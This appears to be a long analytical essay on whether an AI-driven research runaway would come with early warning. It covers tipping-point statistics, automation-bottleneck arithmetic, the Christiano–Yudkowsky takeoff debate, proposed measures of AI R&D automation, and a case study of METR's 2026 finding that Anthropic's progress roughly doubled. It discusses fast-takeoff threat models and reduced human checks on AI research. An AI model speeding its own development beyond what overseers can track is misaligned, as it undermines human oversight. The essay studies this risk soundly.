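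The same thing happens in a simple model of the Earth's temperature, in which conditions shift smoothly from one setting to another. The temperature returns to its stable value when the parameter controlling the shift's speed is 0.18 per year, but runs away when it is 0.19. The shift has the same start and end points in both cases, and a stable state exists throughout.

R-tipping does give a signal in some models where the valley moves at a steady speed and its pull weakens towards the hilltop. If that speed rose slowly towards the critical value, recovery would slow as it does before a fold. Ashwin and colleagues expect methods like those for B-tipping to work in such cases.

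### Ice-age warmings and silent collapses

During the last ice age, the climate around Greenland repeatedly jumped from cold to much warmer, in what are known as Dansgaard–Oeschger events. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, looked for warnings of these jumps by calculating variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window along a detailed ice core. The two statistics did not both rise significantly before any of the warmings. In their simulations, both rose before a fold but not before a jump caused by noise. The times between warmings also fit a memoryless random process, like the waits for new ideas in the model by Li and colleagues. Ditlevsen and Johnsen concluded that noise had caused the warmings and that nobody could predict such a jump until it was about to happen.

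In *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record*, Boers (2018) reached a different conclusion from the same core. Other researchers had since suggested that the cause might be a process operating over decades, so Boers isolated the fluctuations on that timescale and found that variance and autocorrelation rose before a statistically significant number of warmings. The signal was strongest in fluctuations lasting 10 to 50 years. This is fairly good evidence, because theory had suggested in advance where to look. But it doesn't show that a signal came before every warming, so a forecaster could still have missed some.

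In their 2010 study *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning*, Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham questioned how general the signals are. Critical slowing down depends on a smooth landscape, in which the slopes become gentler before the valley disappears. They argued that many ecosystems have no such landscape, because populations respond to crowding in complicated ways and the weather keeps changing. They used several model ecosystems under slowly changing conditions to illustrate that such systems would not show the typical signals.

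Even a true fold can show no warning in the data that people monitor. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* gives three examples from model populations. In the main example, only the number of juveniles shows the warning signal, but fisheries often monitor only older fish. The signal can also be absent altogether, depending on which part of the population the random shocks affect.

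Most outsiders track AI progress through a capabilities index built from released models. The next three routes to a jump could all leave such an index on trend until the jump happens.

### The last human bottleneck

Suppose AI does a share f of research work at negligible cost and in negligible time, while people do the rest. If the researchers spend all their time on what remains, they finish projects 1/(1 − f) times as fast:

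| Share automated (f) | Speed-up | Speed-up after one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.04 |
| 80% | 5 | 5.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 11 |
| 95% | 20 | 25 |
| 98% | 50 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | no limit |

If the automated share rises by one percentage point a month, the speed-up takes 30 months to go from 2x to 5x, ten months to go from 5x to 10x, and only nine to go from 10x to 100x. The automated share rises in a straight line, which could look reassuring, while the speed-up follows a hyperbola.

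This jump does have a precursor, the human share, 1 − f. It is the inverse of the speed-up, so it falls in a straight line to zero, like the inverse speed of a creeping slope. An observer who recorded it could see full automation coming years ahead.

The jump comes without warning if the remaining work is automated all at once. Suppose the last 10% depends on a single skill, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, and one new model masters it. The speed-up would stay at tenfold for months, then jump to whatever the next constraint allows. Forecasters could not predict the date from the past pace of research or the past share of work automated.

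Tests of the last skill holding back automation might give warning of a jump. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can already, in some situations, predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. If scores on tests of this skill kept rising while the automation share stayed flat, an observer would know that the last bottleneck was weakening, but only if they knew which skill it was.

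The formula assumes that extra work on one task cannot make up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli allows for some substitution, measured by σ, and finds that with unlimited computing power the speed-up could reach

(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0, this is the simple formula. At his calibrated value of 0.61, automating half the work could make research up to about six times as productive, and automating 80% up to about 60 times. Limited computing power constrains both figures. If a company can run AI labour equal to 50 times its human workforce, the speed-up in his model cannot exceed 51-fold at any level of automation. Substitution therefore makes the acceleration start earlier, and limited computing power makes the final jump smaller.

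### A single large algorithmic advance

Forethought argues that ordinary improvements could be enough for an intelligence explosion, with no sudden jump in capability. But it also cites an analysis of single techniques applied after a model's main training. In particular domains, these techniques often had the same effect as more than five times the computing power, and occasionally about 100 times. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a fivefold gain equals ten months of progress and a hundredfold gain equals two and a half years. A gain in only one domain would raise a broad index much less, but it could still start a runaway if that domain was AI research.

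A new technique recently changed the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged and companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The analysis describes steady growth before that date and faster steady growth after it, so the earlier trend gave no hint of when the pace would change.

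The company that makes an advance usually knows about it before anyone watching an index does. Researchers tend to test an idea on small models first, and Chan and colleagues note that a full training run can take three months or more. If the idea requires training a new model, the company has at least that long to prepare. But a technique that works on an existing model could be in use almost at once.

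Small tests can also understate an advance. Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones when computing power is scarce. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, an essay on what would reveal a coming runaway, adds that researchers did not immediately recognise the transformer as a major breakthrough. Such an advance might surprise even the people who made it. More precise records of past progress would not help anyone foresee it, as with the tenfold ideas considered earlier.

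### Unused computing power and hidden abilities

A jump can also come from resources that have built up unused. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run if its models matched top human experts. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, compared with only thousands of human researchers at leading AI companies.

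Today's models are not good enough to do that work. If a new model were good enough and cost about as much to run, the company could expand its research workforce at least several hundredfold without buying more chips. It would have to take computing capacity away from customers, and the AI researchers would compete for chips to run experiments on. Still, a small improvement in capability could add a very large amount of research labour.

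The build-up is visible, because companies buy chips and build data centres long before such a model exists. Outsiders can repeat the calculation to see how large the jump could be, but the number of chips doesn't show when a model will be able to use them.

A model's abilities can also go unused. Forethought mentions that asking a language model to "think step by step" can draw out reasoning skills it already has. Software around a model, such as a program that connects several copies into an agent, can also let it solve problems it could not solve alone. Benchmarks miss such abilities until someone finds the right method. Evaluators can try many methods before a model's release, but only those that someone has already thought of.

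In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was a small example of a jump that came without warning only for outsiders. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's analysis, estimates from Anthropic's graph that the model scored about eight points higher on the capabilities index than the company's best model of two months before. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Scores had followed a straight line until then, and the forecaster did not expect the jump, despite having recently written about the future pace of progress. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new, larger class. If so, much of the gain came from a one-off increase in computing power, which Anthropic would have known about while training the model. The forecaster warns that Anthropic's internal benchmarks may exaggerate the jump.

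The table compares the routes:

| Route | Capabilities index beforehand | Where a sign could appear | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation share rises steadily | Progress speeds up | The share of work that people still do | Very little |
| Last bottleneck goes all at once | On trend | Tests of the skill that AI still lacks | Which skill is the last one |
| Large algorithmic advance | On trend | The company's small-scale experiments | Advances that work only at full scale |
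| Unused computing power or ability | On trend | Chip stocks and attempts to draw out abilities | When someone finds a way to use them |

### Would the economy give notice?

The best-known argument about warning comes from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be very valuable, so companies would use it and the economy would speed up.

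World output grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles about every 23 years. To double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year, which would be obvious.

But the prediction could come true with little warning. If output grew by 3% a year for three years and then by 83% in the fourth, it would have doubled in four years, and it could double again in the fifth. Only the fourth year would have looked unusual, and by then output would already be nearly doubling in a year. Christiano expects a smoother acceleration because of his argument about slightly worse AI, but the four-year test doesn't require one.

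Yudkowsky expects less warning. In a published exchange with Christiano in 2021, he argued that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI from raising economic output much until it was so powerful that output no longer mattered. Meanwhile, a company could apply its best systems directly to AI research. He also points to human evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees' and similar in design, but only humans have travelled to the Moon, and nothing earlier apes achieved would have suggested it.

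Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, so large gains in that ability could go unrealised until they arose by chance. AI companies look for useful abilities at every step, so their gains should come gradually. This reply works well for skills that companies can measure and sell, but less well for an ability that nobody has recognised or knows how to draw out.

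Yudkowsky has also compared a runaway to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom triggers slightly less than one other on average and grows if it triggers slightly more, so the physical change at the threshold was tiny. But Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons as they added each layer of material, and worked out in advance which layer would make the reaction sustain itself. The example supports Yudkowsky about outsiders, since anyone watching Chicago's economy would have noticed nothing, but it also shows that people with the right instrument can know precisely when a sharp threshold is coming.

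World output is the wrong measure to watch for warning of an AI runaway, even if Christiano is right about the order of events. Economic statistics come out months late, and a software runaway could be well advanced inside a company before it affected them.

A comment on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* argues that there could be even less warning, because a runaway may depend on some mental ability that people can hardly increase but AI systems can, such as reaching good designs from very few experiments. In that case, nobody could use data on earlier research to predict what happens once AI starts to improve that ability, just as nobody could have used data from before COVID-19 existed to predict how fast it would spread. The essay's author replied that early AI researchers will probably resemble a very large human workforce, so weak returns at that stage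 would make a runaway less likely. The commenter agreed that the probability would fall, but only slowly, since each advance that fails to start a runaway shows only that this advance was not enough.

### Measuring what goes into research

If past capability gives no sign, an observer can measure what produces it. Anthropic itself says that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures. Several of them bear directly on silent jumps:

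| Measure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Which tasks still need people |
| AI-only teams compared with teams of people and AI | Whether people still add anything |
| What AI systems may do without human approval | Which human checks a company has removed |
| How a company divides its computing power | A shift of chips from other uses to automated research |
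| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | A large gain in efficiency |

Comparing teams is especially useful for the last bottleneck. If people improve the results by 30% one year, 15% the next and 5% the year after, their contribution is shrinking, even if the company still lists them on every project. The result depends on the tasks, though, because people may add nothing to short, well-defined problems and still be essential for long, ambiguous ones.

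Some companies already publish measures of inputs, such as OpenAI's number of agent-workdays per human workday. Under the simple bottleneck formula, Anthropic's automation share of 26% in August 2026 would mean a speed-up of 1.35. If the share kept rising at its recent pace of five points a month, it would pass 80% in 11 months and 90% two months later. The remaining tasks are probably harder, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast. But it shows how measures of inputs can give warning of a large acceleration while the effect on research is still modest.

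Experiments on the returns to research would show whether the extra work is likely to feed on itself. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast AI software is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a runaway happens, more than all the other inputs combined. A runaway occurs in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

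### Why input measures can mislead

Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own staff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers at leading laboratories have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. Staff surveys can also understate it. Anthropic used one to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low, and asked the company to report more leading indicators.

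A rising automation share doesn't always mean faster research. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog points out that such measures ignore how AI changes the work a company does. Suppose AI does 80% of the necessary work and research runs five times as fast. For every 100 hours of human work, AI then does the equivalent of 400. If the company also gives AI 1,500 hours' worth of extra tasks that hardly matter, the recorded share rises to 95%. Calculating the speed-up from that share would give 20, although the true figure is still 5. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that more automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace as research gets harder.

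Analysts also disagree about how much faster labour speeds up progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes an Anthropic estimate that seems to imply researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast to double overall progress. Redwood's own guess is about five times. In the bottleneck formula, these figures correspond to automation shares of 97.5% and 80%. At a share of 85%, progress would have more than doubled under Redwood's guess but would be far from doubling under Anthropic's estimate.

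Such disagreements are hard to settle while computing power is growing, because analysts may credit researchers with gains that came from chips and so overestimate the chance of a software runaway. Only a comparison in which labour changes and computing power does not, such as a randomised trial inside a company, can separate the two effects. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* suggests a natural experiment, which is to check whether progress keeps accelerating once chip supplies stop keeping up. The result would be strong evidence, but it might arrive only after a runaway had begun.

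Secrecy is the most serious weakness for anyone outside the companies. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not cover internal research adequately or do not specify what companies must measure. Companies in a race may keep the most informative figures to themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes confidential reports to governments, possibly published as totals for the whole industry. But a large jump at one company can look small in an industry total. If one of five equal-sized companies goes from 30% automation to 80% while the others stay at 30%, the average rises only to 40%. Applying the formula to the average gives a rise in speed-up from 1.4 to 1.7, while that company's own speed-up rises from 1.4 to 5. Governments would need to see each company's figures separately.

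### Jumps that would remain unforeseeable

Good measurements inside companies could show a human bottleneck steadily disappearing. They could also show how large a jump the unused chips would allow, and perhaps which skills AI still needs to use those chips. If a company kept those measurements secret, the jump would surprise the public but not the company.

Nobody could predict when researchers will find an advance whose value appears only at full scale, or a simple method that draws out an ability nobody knew a model had. Nor could anyone predict the timing of a runaway that depends on an ability AI has not yet begun to improve. Each of these jumps starts with a discovery, and measuring today's systems more precisely does not reveal when someone will make it.

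The risk of such a discovery may still be partly measurable. Suppose that, at today's level of research effort, a discovery large enough to start a runaway would come at random about once in 20 years. The chance of one in the next year would then be about 5%. If automation raised research effort tenfold and discoveries came ten times as often, the chance would be about 39% a year. The date would be as unpredictable as before, but anyone tracking research effort would know that the danger had grown. A government could use that knowledge to decide how many safeguards to have in place as the risk changed, since it could not count on a warning before the jump.

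## The acceleration measured at Anthropic in 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, provides a real case to compare with the detection times calculated above. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was the main reason. The case shows how long it took the public to learn that the pace had doubled, and that measuring a doubling is of little help in predicting what comes next.

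### What METR found

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR is funded by donations and took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

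The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the explanatory notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

METR placed the break between the lines at October 2025 and found that scores had since risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and the break. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

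Most of that wider range comes from an assumption about how far apart easy and hard tasks are. Suppose the best model could do half of the easy tasks in one year, half of the medium tasks in the next and half of the hard tasks in the year after. Progress was steady if the step from medium to hard is as large as the step from easy to medium, but the pace doubled if it is twice as large. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well, so more benchmark results of the same kind might not narrow the range.

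When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

METR's overall judgment of "about twice" drew on other evidence too, and not everyone on its team agreed with that figure. METR said a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, those with clear criteria for success.

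METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to scale up training compute faster. It thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

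Readers cannot check much of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered, but its reasons for the 80% figure are mostly hidden. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

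### From the break to publication

| Date | Event | Months since the break |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's pace begins to rise, by METR's later estimate | 0 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview scores well above the old trend | 6 |
| 15 July 2026 | Anthropic's models have plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold, by METR's later judgment | 9 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic says AI has made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast | 10 |
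| Late September 2026 | Anthropic estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it releases Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 |
| 5 November 2026 | METR publishes its estimate of about 2 | 13 |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". By Cotra's account, a developer meets it if it finds, or expects to find, that its models are improving "twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate" from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly automated research rather than growth in compute or other inputs.

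METR compared the recent pace with a 19-month average that included a slow period, but the threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace. A company could therefore double its average pace without quite meeting the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic had already met it. In the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in the filing for its planned share sale only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

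The August statement appeared in a risk report on models that Anthropic had by 15 July. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in its conclusion because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

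Much of the delay came from having too little data. In April, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. That was close to the 6.8 points expected if the slope had doubled six months earlier, in mid-October, but a single jump explained it just as well. The August report came ten months after the break, which is about how long the CUSUM detector described earlier takes on average to detect a doubled pace, assuming an invented noise level.

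The rest of the delay was in reporting. The private August report already contained an estimate close to 2, but the public didn't learn of it for about 12 weeks, more than a fifth of the time between the break and publication. Anthropic may have had strong evidence before August, but outsiders can't tell.

Better questions could have drawn attention to the acceleration sooner. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. By then, the acceleration had been under way for about seven months.

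### A compounding loop

Cotra argues that a doubled pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Progress depends partly on training compute, whose growth has not sped up. To double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two thirds of progress, or 3 times as fast if they supplied half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

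Researchers also need compute to run experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that quadrupling labour only doubles output, then producing algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas faster, so labour must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold speed-up for researchers and notes that this is close to the twelvefold figure in Anthropic's staff polls.

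The agreement is weak support, since the polls are unreliable and the other estimates described earlier put the speed-up needed anywhere from about fivefold to about fortyfold. But Cotra's point about harder ideas matters. If compute grows no faster than before and the doubled pace continues, something must be supplying more and more research effort, and AI is the obvious candidate.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, made the largest published revision. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes to AI 80% of a 0.9 increase in the speed of progress, or about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast, by Daniel Kokotajlo, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026.

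Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather keep than the best human research team. All the forecasters in the group now expect it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Several methods contributed to the revision:

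| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| AI's research judgment keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation figures continue their trend | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

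Three of the four methods assume no further acceleration from automation. Steady progress at the new pace would be enough to bring the date of a dangerous level of capability into 2027 or 2028. A forecast of that date therefore depends less on compounding than a forecast of an extremely fast pace would.

When an event occurs that was very unlikely under a model, either the model was wrong or someone mismeasured the event. Lifland and colleagues mostly look for errors in their model. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall ratio of 1.3, the low end of its range. With the same 80% share, that ratio would put AI's contribution at 1.24. This would leave little to explain, because according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

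The full model also gives later dates when Lifland and colleagues add a second condition, that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. A single measurement of the pace of progress doesn't determine how quickly that pace has recently been increasing, and with only one measurement the model tends to use a fast increase.

### A one-off gain from reinforcement learning

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a simpler explanation. The pace of the public index nearly doubled in 2024, with reasoning models and reinforcement learning, but a breakdown by company shows that this speedup happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not start rising faster until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled.

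Each company doubled its pace once, at different times, and its scores followed a roughly straight line before and after. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration across the industry, one might expect the leading scores to be rising four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration should not be the same effect as OpenAI's, arriving later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, because agents in 2024 were not good enough.

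METR partly agrees, since it also thinks that factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but it disagrees about why progress was still fast a year later. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on an earlier speed-up, expected gains from reinforcement learning to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and companies could no longer multiply spending on it so quickly. If those gains have begun to slow, overall progress will slow too unless another source of progress replaces them.

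On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the initial stage of training, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning comes later and does not affect it. The data are therefore a partial test of whether reinforcement learning explains all of the acceleration. If it did, the loss would have kept falling at its old pace.

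A Chinese article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists the figures. The loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Anthropic's best internal model reached 0.225 in November, a drop of about 0.043 a year since April, which is twice as fast. But the best released model had reached only 0.237, about half as large a drop over the same period.

The apparent doubling of the pace probably overstates the change, because it compares an internal model with earlier models dated by their public release. Those earlier models had also existed inside the company for some time before release. The data are therefore some evidence against reinforcement learning as the only cause, but weaker evidence than a true doubling would be.

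### A jump in April and a steeper slope

Mythos Preview could also have been a one-time jump. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only about one point above the old trend, which is hard to explain if the whole company had been moving at twice its former pace since October. If Mythos was a larger model, as the leaks mentioned earlier suggested, the increase in size could have raised scores once without changing the pace afterwards.

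Mowshowitz grants that the scores of released models alone are consistent with this reading, but says the scores of internal models rule it out because they kept rising at the faster pace. The estimated ratio rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 as Anthropic and then METR added newer models.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. The ratio rose to 1.69 when dprkay moved the change of slope to ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to learn to use the new model. METR's finding on compute makes a jump less likely, although dprkay wonders whether that finding rules out a single large training run or only faster growth from one run to the next.

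dprkay's own best guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice. A series of ever steeper straight lines would be a continuing acceleration, so this reading is not necessarily more reassuring than METR's. It would mean that the average since October 2025 hides a recent rise.

### Evidence from other companies

If AI were strongly accelerating research at Anthropic, companies with similar models should see some of the same effect. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily, although Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which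 DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, 29 November). Both statements could be true, because a company might need growing help from AI just to keep its index rising steadily as ideas get harder to find. But the October report is better evidence about the pace, since it rests on measurements and Kavukcuoglu gave only an opinion about causes.

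Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more broadly that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Extrapolating METR's time horizon from capability scores suggests that the best models in September 2026 can complete tasks that take a person almost 27 hours, with 80% reliability. But Naam uses internal company data to estimate time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

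A gap of that size is a serious problem for forecasts of when AI will replace researchers, but it doesn't by itself affect the pace. If benchmarks always overstated ability by the same factor, a doubling of the pace would still be a doubling. Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts had projected. That finding is more relevant to acceleration, but it covers only four months and a different company. Naam had little data on Anthropic because Anthropic publishes less, and he calls its redactions irresponsible.

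Another sceptic, Grendel1209 (2026), cites OpenAI's report on its own research in *Grendel1209's Shortform*. Researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had grown by about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. Grendel1209 argues that since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, a twofold acceleration at one company should have been visible at the other. The flat number of experiments suggests a shortage of compute, though researchers could still speed up progress by choosing better experiments without running more of them.

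OpenAI's data also contain a much sharper break than Anthropic's, which shows that a single measure can mislead. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, tested on its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that this loss has fallen 7.1 times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. OpenAI's scores on capability indices did not accelerate nearly as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this gap, that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output.

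The break may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up, and the pace should drop again once it has caught up.

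### Why a change of slope does not show a continuing rise

If equal gains on an index represent equal multiplications of capability, two straight lines with a break between them show two periods of exponential growth, the second faster than the first. Growth at either rate would never become infinite in a finite time. Under hyperbolic growth, which would, the line would keep getting steeper instead of straightening again after the break.

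Fitting two lines cannot distinguish a one-time jump in pace from a continuing acceleration, because the method gives a single ratio in both cases. If Anthropic's pace had risen along a hyperbola from its old level in October 2025 to twice that level a year later, the average pace over the year would have been only 1.4 times the old one, and a two-line fit would give a ratio close to 1.4. A reported ratio of 1.9 could mean that the pace jumped to 1.9 times its old level and stayed there. It could also mean that the pace rose along a hyperbola starting in October 2025, in which case it would have reached about 4.3 times its old level a year later.

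Kaplan's post contains scores that are newer than METR's data, and they make such a steep hyperbola unlikely. This table turns the scores listed by 机器之心 into yearly rates:

| Models compared | Index scores | Approximate interval | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, released 2024–25 | 130 to 140.5 | 8 months | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5.5, released June to September 2026 | 169.9 to 177.4 | 3 months | 30 |
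| Internal models, August to November 2026 | 175.8 to 186.3 | 3 months | 42 |
| Internal models, September to November 2026 | 181.8 to 186.3 | 2 months | 27 |

The last two rows end with the same model, but one suggests that the pace has almost tripled since 2024–25 and the other that it has not quite doubled. With so few models, an analyst can find either further acceleration or a steady pace by choosing where to start.

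The last row is still evidence against the steep hyperbola, which predicts a gain of about 11 points between September and November. The index gained 4.5, close to the nearly 5 points expected at METR's estimated pace of about 29 points a year. A gentler hyperbola, whose pace reaches twice its old level in October 2026, also predicts about 5, so it can't be distinguished from a steady doubled pace using these scores.

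### Where the estimate of one year comes from

Cotra's headline figure, superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, agrees with the rule that under hyperbolic growth the time left equals the time the pace took to double. If Anthropic's pace doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, the blow-up would come around October 2027. In its general form, the rule divides the time over which the pace rose by the proportional increase. Small changes in the inputs make a large difference:

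| Assumption about the rise in pace | Time left |
|---|---|
| Doubled in 12 months | 12 months |
| Rose 1.7-fold in 12 months (AI's share only) | 17 months |
| AI's contribution rose from 1.2 to 1.7 times in six months | 14 months |
| Rose 1.4-fold in 12 months (all developers) | 30 months |
| Rose 2.9-fold in 12 months (METR's highest alternative) | 6 months |
| Rose 1.1-fold in 12 months (METR's lowest alternative) | 10 years |

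All the rows depend on the same three conditions. First, the pace must have risen smoothly and still been rising at the end of the period. If it jumped in October 2025 and has been level since, the rule doesn't apply, and the pace would stay at twice its old level. Second, the ratio must describe the current pace, whereas METR's 1.9 is an average since the break. Third, the rise must come from AI speeding up AI research, since neither hiring nor a new training method speeds itself up.

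The feedback must then stay as strong. Returns to research must not decline, experiments must have enough compute, and the time needed to train and deploy a model must keep shrinking. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Finally, index points must measure capability on the right scale, since the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the scale used.

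The one-year figure therefore follows from one particular reading of the data. The public evidence that the pace has increased is much stronger than the evidence that it is still increasing.

### What further data would show

Further scores from the best internal models would start to separate the readings during 2027. The following table assumes an old pace of 15 points a year and a pace of about twice that in late 2026. It gives the number of points the index would gain after November 2026:

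| What happens to the pace | By February 2027 | By May 2027 | By August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the old level | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Stays at twice the old level | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| Keeps rising along a hyperbola | 10 | 24 | 51 |

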